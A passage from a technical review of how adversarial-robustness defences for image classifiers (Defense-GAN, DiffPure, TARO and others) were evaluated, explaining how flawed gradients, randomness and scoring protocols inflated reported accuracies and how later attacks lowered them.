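The tests used two datasets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with 10,000 test images. Most of the attacks were versions of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step version of PGD. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack takes many steps and has no fixed limit on the size of the change.

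FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 77/255, which is nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Digits mostly remain readable after such a change, but Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that clothing often becomes unrecognisable, so some of the errors on Fashion-MNIST don't reflect a weakness in the defence.

The table gives the accuracy of Defense-GAN-Rec with four classifiers, all using L = 200 and R = 10. The substitute network is the same in every case.

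| Classifier | Digits, white-box FGSM | Digits, white-box Carlini–Wagner | Digits, FGSM on a substitute | Clothing, white-box FGSM | Clothing, FGSM on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 98.9% | 91.4% | 87.9% | 47.9% |
| B | 95.6% | 91.6% | 88.4% | 62.9% | 37.2% |
| C | 98.9% | 98.9% | 92.2% | 89.6% | 48.7% |
| D | 98.0% | 98.3% | 91.6% | 87.5% | 40.1% |

The white-box columns are full-pipeline accuracies, because the attacker computed gradients through both the search and the classifier. Without the defence, the same classifiers had accuracies of 2% to 33% on digits and 8% to 14% on clothing under white-box FGSM. Adding a little random noise before the FGSM step gave similar results to plain FGSM.

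The substitute columns are closest to blind accuracy, but the attacker knows even less than in an ordinary blind attack, which targets the real classifier.

Samangouei and colleagues also varied L and R. The next two tables use a fifth classifier, again trained on reconstructions. The "clean" columns give its accuracy on reconstructed clean images, and the "attacked" columns its accuracy under an FGSM attack computed on a substitute model. R is 10 in the first table.

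| Steps L | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked | Clothing, clean | Clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 40.4% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% | 86.8% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 48.1% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 51.2% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 51.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 55.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 53.4% |

Clean accuracy keeps rising with the number of search steps, because a longer search produces a more faithful copy. Accuracy under attack peaks and then falls, because a sufficiently faithful copy includes part of the perturbation. On digits, it falls by 2.4 points after 800 steps, well outside the reported scatter of about half a point. On clothing, the fall is within the scatter.

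The number of starts matters even more. In this table L is 100.

| Starts R | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked | Clothing, clean | Clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% | 84.3% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 67.2% | 89.9% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% | 92.6% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 48.1% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% | not reported | not reported |

With 2,000 gradient steps in total, Defense-GAN classifies digits under attack more accurately using 20 searches of 100 steps (94.6%) than 10 searches of 200 (92.1%). But this comparison used one particular perturbation, computed by an attacker who ignored the search. Samangouei and colleagues warn that the number of steps per search (L) and the number of searches (R) may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

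### Signs that the attacks had failed

In the first table, classifier A kept 87.9% accuracy on clothing against a white-box attacker, who knew everything, but only 47.9% against a black-box attacker, who knew almost nothing, though both used FGSM with the same budget. This should have raised suspicion. A white-box attacker can also train a substitute, so the white-box robust accuracy can be no higher than 47.9%. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the low black-box accuracies on clothing to the large budget, but that cannot explain why the white-box attacker did so much worse with the same budget. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the typical symptoms of gradient masking.

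The likely cause is the search. Each of its steps computes a new code from the previous one:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta_t\,\nabla_z\|G(z_t)-x\|_2^2$$

Here η_t is the step size. To find out how changing a pixel of x would affect the final reconstruction, the attacker has to differentiate through all L updates. With L = 200, the gradient can easily vanish or explode. FGSM is particularly badly suited to this because it uses its whole perturbation budget in one gradient step and can't correct a wrong direction later.

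Samangouei and colleagues presented this difficulty as an advantage. Classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200, and they concluded that a longer search makes the defence more robust against such attacks. But they also found that the fifth classifier's accuracy on clean reconstructions rose from 92.7% to 98.6% over the same range, so the improvement under attack may be due only to better reconstructions.

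Perturbations computed on a substitute network avoid the broken gradients, but they are still weak because the attacker never checks whether they survive the reconstruction. Any that survive do so by chance. Such a test measures how well perturbations transfer from one network to another, and an attacker who accounts for the reconstruction can do much better.

The clearest warning is in the Carlini–Wagner results. An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn a 3 into a 7, so a working unlimited attack should succeed on every image. Athalye and colleagues point out that the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 30% of images for the most vulnerable model in the paper and on under 5% for the strongest. They concluded that differentiating through the search breaks the gradients.

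*Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) lists Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST as 98.1% under FGSM and 98.9% under PGD, and on Fashion-MNIST as 81.4% and 85.2%. PGD takes many steps where FGSM takes one, so it should lower accuracy more. Accuracy is higher under PGD on both datasets, so PGD is probably getting stuck.

### Attacks that searched where the defence searches

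Athalye and colleagues tried two ways around the broken gradients. In the first, they searched G's own outputs for adversarial examples, looking for a code z whose image G(z) was close to the test image but received the wrong label. This attack requires differentiating only through G and the classifier, once each, and not through Defense-GAN's search for a reconstruction.

The attack worked on every image if the defence searched perfectly for the closest match. A perfect search would return the altered image unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel it. The attack needed an average change of about 2.1 in ℓ2 size, compared with 1.45 for a classifier with no defence. Changing one pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 size of 1, and changing 16 pixels this way has a size of 4. The attack failed against the real Defense-GAN because the imperfect search changed the image slightly, which often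 restored the right label.

Their second attack, BPDA, used "output equals input" as the stand-in for the search and reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55% with changes of size up to 4. In a conference talk, Athalye and Carlini (2018) said they had broken Defense-GAN "only partially" and offered it to the audience as a challenge.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, took up the challenge. Their "overpowered attack" originally looks for two codes that generate nearly identical images with different labels. It is overpowered because the attacker chooses both images. Against Defense-GAN they fixed one of the two, so that the attacker had to start from a real test image x with correct label y and stay within the same limit of size 4:

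$$\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)+\sigma\,\tau/\|\tau\|_2),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|G(z)-x\|_2\le 4$$

C is the classifier, and the loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the correct class's score. The term with τ adds random noise of size σ to the generated image, and the attacker uses EOT, averaging the loss over 100 draws of the noise. The earlier attack on G's outputs failed because the defence returns an image near G(z) instead of G(z) itself. EOT solves this by looking for an image whose neighbours are misclassified too.

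The defence's accuracy under this attack also depends on L, the number of gradient-descent steps, and R, the number of random restarts, so it has no single value. Athalye and colleagues had run the defence's search for 20,000 steps, far longer than its inventors did. Jalal and colleagues tested both versions on all 10,000 MNIST test images.

| Evaluation on MNIST | Steps L | Starts R | Attack | Limit on the change | Accuracy |
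|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samangouei and colleagues, classifier A | 200 | 10 | FGSM on a substitute | 0.3 per pixel | 91.4% |
| Samangouei and colleagues, classifier A | 200 | 10 | Carlini–Wagner, white-box | none | 98.9% |
| Athalye and colleagues | 20,000 | 20 | BPDA | ℓ2 size 4 | 55% |
| Jalal and colleagues | 20,000 | 20 | overpowered attack with EOT | ℓ2 size 4 | 3% |
| Jalal and colleagues | 200 | 10 | overpowered attack with EOT | ℓ2 size 4 | 5% |

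The second and last rows are the fairest comparison. The search settings are the same and the later attacker worked under a stricter limit, yet accuracy fell from 98.9% to 5%. Differences between the trained networks could explain only a small part of that gap. The drop from 55% to 3% is similarly clear, because the limit and search settings are the same and the sampling error on 10,000 images is at most half a percentage point.

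The 5% figure may be slightly too low for an attacker with one attempt. A search of only 200 steps gives different reconstructions from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried six noise sizes σ for each image. If they counted an image as broken when any of the six attempts worked, the attacker had up to six chances against a randomised defence.

More importantly, a size limit of 4 is generous for MNIST. In the same paper, Jalal and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers with limits of 1.5 and 2.5. Their result shows that Defense-GAN has almost no robustness at size 4, but it doesn't show how well the defence would do against smaller changes.

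Samangouei and colleagues also proposed detecting attacks by measuring the distance between x and its reconstruction G(z\*), since a large distance means the image has probably been tampered with. This worked well against FGSM when the perturbation was large. But the overpowered attack produces images that G can generate, so an accurate search should find a near-perfect match and the detector would presumably miss the attack.

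### Ranking sites that mix protocols

Published accuracies for Defense-GAN range from 3% to 98.9%, so anyone who lists a single figure has to choose among them. HyperAI's *Adversarial Defense On Mnist*, a public ranking with two entries, lists Defense-GAN at 85.29%, ahead of the rival PuVAE at 81.33%. The page credits the 85.29% figure to the Defense-GAN paper, but it comes from the PuVAE paper.

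In *PuVAE*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019) rebuild the image with a different kind of generative model, which is much faster because it needs a single pass instead of a search. They also ran Defense-GAN themselves for comparison, with 200 steps and 20 starts. They computed the perturbations on the classifier alone, so the accuracies they report are blind. Both figures in the ranking are for one classifier under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. PuVAE wins five of the paper's eight such comparisons on MNIST (two classifiers and four attacks), so the order of the ranking depends on which comparison is used.

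Research papers can mix protocols too. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* puts Defense-GAN's accuracy under BPDA at 55% in a table of attacks with a per-pixel budget of 0.3. That equals the result of Athalye and colleagues, who limited the ℓ2 size instead, and the text attributes the corresponding drop on MNIST to earlier work. The number was probably copied from one threat model into another. (A separate table for Fashion-MNIST gives 26.61% under BPDA.)

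The mismatch is worse on a similar list for ImageNet, which ranks a reconstruction method called NOMARO (99.8%) above feature denoising (49.5%). Taken at face value, these figures would make NOMARO twice as robust.

*NOMARO* (Sinha, Dash and Puhan, 2022) borrows its method from radio communication. The defense runs an attack on the incoming image to make an altered copy, then blends the two with weights that depend on their similarity. The abstract reports good results against a white-box Carlini–Wagner attack and a black-box Square Attack, but it gives no perturbation budget. It also doesn't specify whether the white-box attacker's gradients passed through the blending step. If they didn't, the white-box attack didn't account for the defense.

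The 99.8% is also too high to be an ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used a standard network that labelled 78.0% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, and the figure for the undefended network in the feature denoising paper was 78.91%. Blending an attacked picture with an altered copy of itself is very unlikely to raise accuracy to 99.8%. More likely, the percentage counts only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, or only a small selection of images. One ImageNet defence that Athalye and colleagues broke had reported its accuracy the first way.

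The 49.5% comes from a far stricter test. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, added blocks that smooth out noise in a network's internal features, and trained the whole network on attacked images. They tested it on all 50,000 validation images with the five best attacks from a 2017 competition, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all five. The attacks had no access to the network, but each could change every pixel value by up to 32/256, about eight times the limit on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard and twice the limit used in training. The winning defence from the 2017 competition scored 0.04% on this test, and 13.4% when Xie and colleagues left out the two attacks that hurt it most.

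In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini likens such comparisons to claiming that a simple network is better than an advanced one because the simple one scores 99% on MNIST and the advanced one scores 95% on CIFAR. He calls this the most common kind of comparison in the literature.

The feature denoising paper reports several other figures that the list's compiler could have used instead of 49.5%. Against white-box PGD at 16/256, a version with fewer denoising blocks kept 55.7% accuracy after 10 attack steps and 42.6% after 2,000. The attacker had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. A related network won the 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers on a secret set of images. None of these figures is comparable with NOMARO's 99.8%.

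## DiffPure: how one defence's robust accuracy fell as the evaluation changed

DiffPure rebuilds images as Defense-GAN does, but it replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) reported that DiffPure had 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at the usual budget of 8/255. Later evaluations have found accuracy as low as 10%. The evaluations differ in how the attacker computed gradients, what the attacker knew, and how many times the evaluator purified each image.

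### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first adds random noise to the incoming image x:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen step t\* grows, so a later step means more noise and less of the original image. The diffusion model then removes the noise over many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops adding noise at step 100 of 1,000. With the usual schedule, the noise then has a standard deviation of a little over 40 on the 0–255 pixel scale, about five times the largest change the attacker may make.

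The noise should swamp the perturbation, and the diffusion model, trained only on clean images, should then restore the picture without it. Nie and colleagues proved that attacked and clean images become statistically more alike as noise is added to both. But as *NADD* points out, this doesn't guarantee that the restored image belongs to the same class as the original. With too much noise, some dogs are restored as cats even when the image was never attacked.

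DiffPure's randomness enters at the start and again at every denoising step, where the model adds a little fresh noise.

### The published figures

Lee and Kim re-tested DiffPure in 2023, and three more groups followed. In *ADBM* (2024), Li, Sun and colleagues re-tested it and proposed their own purifier. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), Liu, Liu and colleagues investigated how much of the robustness comes from randomness. In *DiffBreak* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu looked for errors in the earlier attacks. In the table, "draws" are the random purifications over which EOT averages each gradient.

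| Evaluation | Gradients | Attack | Images | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint method | AutoAttack | 512 | one purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | from a shortened purifier | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 512 | one purification | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 512 | one purification | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues | exact | PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws | 1,024 | one purification | 55.96% |
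| Liu and colleagues | exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 1,024 | one purification | 48.93% |
| Liu and colleagues, smaller diffusion model | exact | PGD, attacker knows the noise | 1,024 | one purification with that noise | 16.80% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | AutoAttack, 10 steps | 256 | one purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | AutoAttack, 100 steps, 10 draws | 256 | wrong if any of ten purifications fails | 17.19% |
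| Kassis and colleagues | exact | AutoAttack, 100 steps, 10 draws | 256 | majority label of ten purifications | 39.45% |

Liu and Wei summarise part of this history as a fall from 70.64% to 46.84%, 45.83% and finally 16.8%. The last figure is for a variant of DiffPure with a smaller network, so the sequence does not show a single model's accuracy falling as attacks improved. That variant scored 47.27% under an ordinary attack, so the attacker's knowledge of the noise lowered its accuracy by about 30 points, rather than the 54 points between the first and last figures.

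The 45.83% doesn't quite fit the sequence either. Li and colleagues compare it with earlier results of 71.29% and 51.13%, rather than 70.64% and 46.84%, most likely because they used a larger classifier. Elsewhere in the table, Kassis and colleagues used the larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier for their last two results, while Liu and colleagues used WideResNet-28-10.

### Getting the gradient right

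To attack the whole pipeline, the attacker has to carry the gradient back from the classifier through every denoising step. Storing everything that each step computed takes an impractical amount of memory, so evaluators have tried three ways around it:

- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards. It is exact in theory, but numerical errors can build up in the solver.
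- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes the gradient through this shorter chain and uses it against the full purifier.
- Gradient checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed. The result is exact if the recomputation matches the original run.

Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim ran the same PGD attack with EOT using adjoint gradients and surrogate gradients, with no other changes. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate ones, so about 27 points of its apparent robustness came from a poor gradient. Liu and Wei describe the 46.84% as a full-gradient result, but for DiffPure it was obtained with surrogate gradients. Accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA, which many earlier purification papers had treated as the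 strongest available attack.

Li and colleagues then used checkpointing to get exact gradients. They measured 45.83%, only a point below Lee and Kim's figure and well within the sampling error on 512 images. They also cite a figure of 51.13%, but even that 5.3-point gap is only modest evidence that exact gradients strengthen the attack, since the standard error of such a difference can be as much as 3.1 points. Doubling the draws to 40 gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.16%. PGD with EOT therefore seems to level off at about 46% when the evaluator purifies each image once, though a differently designed attack could still do better.

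AutoAttack did worse than PGD even with surrogate gradients, leaving DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, which counts an altered image as a success as soon as the classifier mislabels it once. Because the purifier is random, the attack may settle on an image that fooled the classifier only by chance. When the evaluator purifies that image again for the final score, the classifier often labels it correctly. They changed the code to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's robust accuracy then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, almost the same as their PGD result of 55.96%.

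Nie and colleagues had checked for gradient masking. DiffPure kept 89.58% accuracy against AutoAttack perturbations computed on the classifier alone, and 85.42% against Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Since neither attack lowered accuracy further than the gradient-based attack on DiffPure itself, they concluded that DiffPure was insensitive to gradient masking. RobustBench's reliability flag relies on the same reasoning, which failed badly here. Square Attack keeps changes that appear to help, and with a random purifier a useless change can appear to help by luck. Square Attack was therefore hampered too, and comparing one hampered attack with another can't rule out gradient masking.

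### The faults that DiffBreak corrects

Kassis and colleagues went through the code of earlier checkpointing attacks and found problems in all of it. They list five:

- Evaluators averaged too few draws, because standard attack code purifies the copies one after another. The averaged gradient was then very noisy.
- A widely used software library rounds the time steps. If the attack code doesn't account for this, the denoiser runs at slightly different times when the gradient is recomputed.
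- Some code drew new noise for the recomputation. This hardly matters for DiffPure, because the noise cancels out of its gradient, but it can mislead attacks on purifiers whose later steps depend on the noise.
- Some purifiers, such as GDMP, use the incoming image to guide every denoising step. This gives the attacker a second path from the image to the label, which earlier code ignored. Following it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute unless told to.
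- The code for DiffHammer, the adaptive attack that looks for vulnerable random paths, was effectively using Lee and Kim's surrogate when it should have computed exact gradients, and it implemented the surrogate incorrectly.

Their replacement, DiffGrad, fixes all five and also purifies many copies in parallel, which makes larger numbers of draws affordable.

With one purification per image, the corrections made less difference than the paper suggests. Kassis and colleagues report lowering DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% from the 62.11% reported by Liu and colleagues. But 62.11% came from the faulty AutoAttack, and Liu and colleagues had already corrected it to 56.25%. The 48.05% was measured on 256 images, with a standard error of about 3 points, so it can't be told apart from Lee and Kim's earlier 46.84%. DiffGrad needed 10 attack steps where Lee and Kim took 200, so accurate gradients may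 save the attacker a lot of computation.

Kassis and colleagues also argue that purification fails because an attack with correct gradients works on the diffusion model itself and steers it towards images that the classifier mislabels. This challenges the usual argument for DiffPure, which is that the diffusion model pulls every image back towards natural ones. Their theorem describes the attacker as optimising the model's weights, but the weights stay fixed and the attacker changes the images that the model receives at each step. The practical point still holds, because the purifier is a neural network like the classifier and is not guaranteed to produce sensible output on inputs chosen to mislead it.

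If so, special attack techniques for diffusion purifiers may be unnecessary. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) added losses at the individual diffusion steps and reduced a similar purifier's accuracy to 63.28%, from 76.56% under a BPDA attack. (The attack budget was 4/255, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.) When Kassis and colleagues reran DiffAttack with correct gradients, it did no better than the standard attack against DiffPure's majority label, and it did worse on ImageNet.

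### When the attacker knows the noise

Liu and colleagues removed the randomness from the attacker's point of view. They gave the attacker the exact noise that the purifier would use in the final test, so that the attack could target one fixed function. The experiment used the smaller diffusion model, and they revealed the noise in parts:

| What the attacker knows besides the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
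| nothing more | 47.27% |
| the noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| the noise added while denoising | 35.25% |
| all of the noise | 16.80% |

Revealing the noise DiffPure adds at the start lowered robust accuracy by less than two points as long as the denoising noise stayed secret, although the usual explanation is that the starting noise provides most of the defence. A second variant, which adds no noise while denoising, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the starting noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers are robust mainly because attackers can't predict them, and that they are poor at removing perturbations.

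The effect of adding more randomness fits this account. When Liu and colleagues added an extra random correction to DiffPure's denoising, its accuracy under attack rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 89.26% to 85.25%.

Liu and Wei ran the same kind of test independently when they measured the drop from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and BPDA, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They split the measured robustness into two parts:

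$$\text{measured robustness} = \text{robustness with the noise fixed} + \text{remainder due to randomness}$$

EOT should in principle deal with the remainder, but Liu and Wei argue that it can't, because it is a transfer attack. The attacker optimises a perturbation against the average of many purifiers, one for each random draw, while the final test uses a single new draw, which amounts to a different purifier. The perturbation has to transfer from the average to that purifier, just as perturbations from a substitute network had to transfer to Defense-GAN.

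They tested this by computing perturbations against one fixed draw and evaluating them on another. DiffPure kept 77.4% accuracy, close to its score under plain PGD. Perturbations for two different draws were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. With EOT, the correlation with the best attack on a given draw rose only to 0.17.

To explain why such a weak correlation matters so much, Liu and Wei picture the perturbations that fool a network as a narrow cap around one worst direction. A perturbation succeeds if it points far enough towards the centre of the cap, and its other components hardly matter. To test this, they took 1,000 images and an undefended classifier, and gradually rotated perturbations from random directions towards the adversarial one. Accuracy typically stayed high and then dropped sharply, as they had predicted.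 For a diffusion purifier, each draw of the noise has its own cap, and an attacker who doesn't know the draw will usually miss that cap.

The cap model also predicts that attacks with a higher correlation would reduce accuracy more. Liu and Wei have no measurements at correlations between 0.2 and 1, so most of the predicted curve is untested. Liu and colleagues did find that using more EOT draws brings the attack closer to the best direction and reduces accuracy, with diminishing returns.

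Their description of EOT seems right, but the behaviour they describe isn't a defect if the attacker can't know the noise draw. Such an attacker wants the perturbation that fools the purifier on as many draws as possible, and that perturbation needn't resemble the best attack on any single draw. The correlation of 0.17 therefore shows how much easier the attack becomes once the noise is known, not that EOT works badly.

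### When the attacker can try again

A random purifier that usually gives the right answer will still fail if someone submits the same image often enough. Evaluators capture this with worst-case-of-N accuracy, which both DiffHammer and DiffBreak use with N = 10:

$$\text{worst-case-of-}N\text{ accuracy} = 1-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\max_{1\le i\le N}A_{ij}$$

S is the number of images, and A_ij is 1 if the classifier mislabels purification i of image j and 0 otherwise.

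Suppose the classifier mislabels an image on 10% of purifications. The chance of ten correct labels in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one wrong label in ten tries is about 65%. An evaluator who purifies the image once will probably record it as robust.

Worst-case accuracy can't be calculated from single-purification accuracy alone, because it also depends on how the failures are spread across images. In all three test sets below, one purification gives 90% accuracy on average. The majority column counts a label as wrong if at least six of the ten purifications fail.

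| Failure rates in the test set | One purification | All ten correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| every image fails 10% of the time | 90% | 34.9% | over 99.9% |
| half the images never fail, half fail 20% of the time | 90% | 55.4% | 99.7% |
| a tenth of the images always fail, the rest never do | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If accuracy with one purification is a, worst-case-of-N accuracy must lie between a^N and a. For an accuracy of 90% and ten purifications, that range is 35% to 90%. The lowest value occurs when every image has the same chance of being misclassified. Only purifying each image repeatedly can narrow the range.

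For DiffPure, the DiffHammer paper reported a worst-case-of-10 accuracy of 22.66%. Kassis and colleagues reran its attacks with their corrected gradients:

| Attack on DiffPure | As reported with DiffHammer | With DiffGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 36.91% | 17.19% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% |

The corrections lowered each figure by 12 to 20 points. This is much stronger evidence that the gradient faults mattered than the single-purification comparison, although part of the standard attack's drop may come from switching from PGD to AutoAttack. In the right-hand column, DiffHammer broke 18 more of the 256 images than the standard attack, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors even if one treats the two results as independent. DiffHammer's search for vulnerable paths therefore probably does help against DiffPure on this measure, though Kassis and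 colleagues dismiss the differences within that column as random variation.

The measure is also harsher than "ten tries" suggests. The evaluator purifies the image ten times at every attack step and stops at the first failure, so an image can be purified 1,000 times over 100 steps. If each purification had a constant 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the image would still have a 63% chance of counting as broken. A real attacker with ten submissions would more likely prepare one altered image in advance and submit it ten times. To measure that, the evaluator would have to freeze the final image and purify it ten more times with fresh noise. Robust accuracy would then probably be higher than 17.19%.

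A chance failure thus made DiffPure look too robust under the faulty AutoAttack, which stopped too early and then scored the image on a new purification. It has the opposite effect on DiffBreak's worst-case measure, which counts the failure itself.

Kassis and colleagues make another comparison with Liu and colleagues that depends on the scoring. They purified each final image 20 times, counted it as broken if any purification failed, and got 30.86%. They present this as a 25-point improvement on Liu and colleagues' corrected 56.25% under the same protocol. But Liu and colleagues describe using the 20 purifications to choose the most damaging candidate, not to count an image as broken after one error. Their 56.25% also nearly equals their ordinary PGD result, which would be surprising if one failure in 20 were enough to break an image. Much of the 25-point difference probably comes from the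 stricter scoring.

### Which figure fits which attacker

Liu and colleagues regard the randomness as real protection. They ran an attack that followed the average gradient over 128 possible noise settings. The classifier's loss rose far less than when the attack targeted one known setting. They take this as evidence that no single perturbation direction works for every noise setting. The experiment used one-step attacks on 128 images and measured loss, not accuracy, so it provides little evidence of what a long attack could achieve.

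They also argue that testing with known noise is sometimes realistic, because an attacker might learn the random number generator's seed. If the operator keeps the noise secret, the 16.80% and 23.7% figures understate the protection, perhaps by a lot. These figures are still useful for research because they measure how well the purifier resists attack when its noise isn't secret.

Single-purification accuracy fits an attacker who gets one attempt and can't see the noise. Over a whole test set, one draw per image gives an unbiased estimate of how often such an attempt fails, and more draws only make the estimate more precise. Kassis and colleagues call the metric statistically invalid because one draw can't reveal how often the defence fails on a given image. They are right about individual images, but this doesn't bias the estimate for the test set. They also criticise DiffHammer's average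 over all purifications because a few fragile images can dominate it, but that average is the right quantity for an attacker with one attempt.

It becomes misleading once attackers can resubmit. The DiffHammer paper justified N = 10 by citing a login system that locks the user out after ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues reply that spam filters and similar systems have no such limit. An image with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 submissions. For these systems, even worst-case-of-10 accuracy overstates robustness against an attacker who keeps resubmitting a finished image, and the operator needs to know the failure rate itself.

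### Majority voting

Kassis and colleagues propose purifying the image K times, classifying every copy and returning the most common label, so that one unlucky draw no longer decides the outcome. With ten copies, DiffPure's accuracy under the standard attack was 39.45%, compared with 17.19% when a single failure counted. GDMP's accuracy rose less, from 7.03% to 16.8%. On ImageNet, with eight copies and a budget of 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy with one of the classifiers rose from 12.11% to 29.69%.

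Voting doesn't help every image. If an image is misclassified on 30% of purifications, the majority label will nearly always be right, but if it is misclassified on 70%, the majority label will almost always be wrong. Voting therefore makes an attack more reliable when the attacker can push the failure rate above half. This may partly explain why DiffPure's robust accuracy is lower with voting (39.45%) than with a single purification (48.05%), although the attack on the voting system also ran for ten times as many steps.

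The result bears on the claim that no direction works for all draws. The majority label was right for 91.02% of clean images and 39.45% of attacked ones, so for about half of the test images the attacker found one perturbation that fooled more than half of ten random purifications. Randomness protects some images well and others hardly at all. Checking the vote at every step again favours the attacker somewhat, but chance alone rarely produces a wrong majority.

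Larger votes were more robust to attacks within the per-pixel budget. To defeat these votes, Kassis and colleagues adapted a method for removing watermarks from images. Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels independently, and DiffPure's noise masks such fine-grained changes. The new attack blends each pixel of the altered image with its neighbours, using a separate learned filter for every pixel. The resulting changes are smoother and survive the noise better. Against a vote of 128 copies, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with the other.

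The attack uses a different threat model, which has no per-pixel limit but keeps LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, below 0.05. Kassis and colleagues argue that people don't notice changes of that size. Their result is a serious warning for anyone who wants to deploy DiffPure, but it doesn't lower the 39.45% robust accuracy at 8/255.

### What newer purifiers report

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, report much higher figures for a purifier that works by optimisation. TARO adds both light and heavy noise to the image and denoises each copy. The heavily noised copy loses most of the attack along with fine detail, and the lightly noised copy keeps the detail. TARO combines them into a target, moves the image towards it and repeats the procedure. In the version with two noise levels, TARO-2, the target is

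$$u = u_{\text{coarse}} + \gamma\,(u_{\text{fine}} - u_{\text{coarse}})$$

where u_coarse comes from the heavily noised copy, u_fine from the lightly noised one, and γ controls how much detail returns.

The main TARO test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 used PGD with 20 steps and 20 EOT draws. TARO-2 kept 88.27% accuracy, and a version with three noise levels kept 88.57%. The same comparison lists DiffPure at 51.25%. TARO's scores would be about 15 points above the best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so the protocol deserves a close look.

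The attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient through TARO's repeated updates instead of the full gradient. Wesego and Rooshenas also used 20 draws in the defence, which presumably means that TARO averages its prediction over 20 purifications. That would make it closer to majority voting than to DiffPure's single purification. They acknowledge the problem with the gradient and ran a stricter test, using AutoAttack with EOT and the full gradient through the whole process. They ran this test on only 128 images to save computation.

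| Purifier | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT, full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 87.50% |

Score-Opt-O and AAOpt are earlier purifiers that also use optimisation. TARO-2-AA combines TARO with AAOpt's learned model of adversarial perturbations, which must be trained on attacked images.

TARO-2 lost 17 points under the stricter test. Its 23-point lead over Score-Opt-O disappeared, although with 128 images the 95% interval for TARO-2 runs from about 63% to 79%. Score-Opt-O did better under AutoAttack than under PGD, so AutoAttack wasn't the stronger attack on every purifier. Since each result is an upper bound, the lower figure in each row is the better estimate of robust accuracy. That leaves TARO-2-AA at 86.91%, but nobody in this comparison attacked it with PGD and the full gradient.

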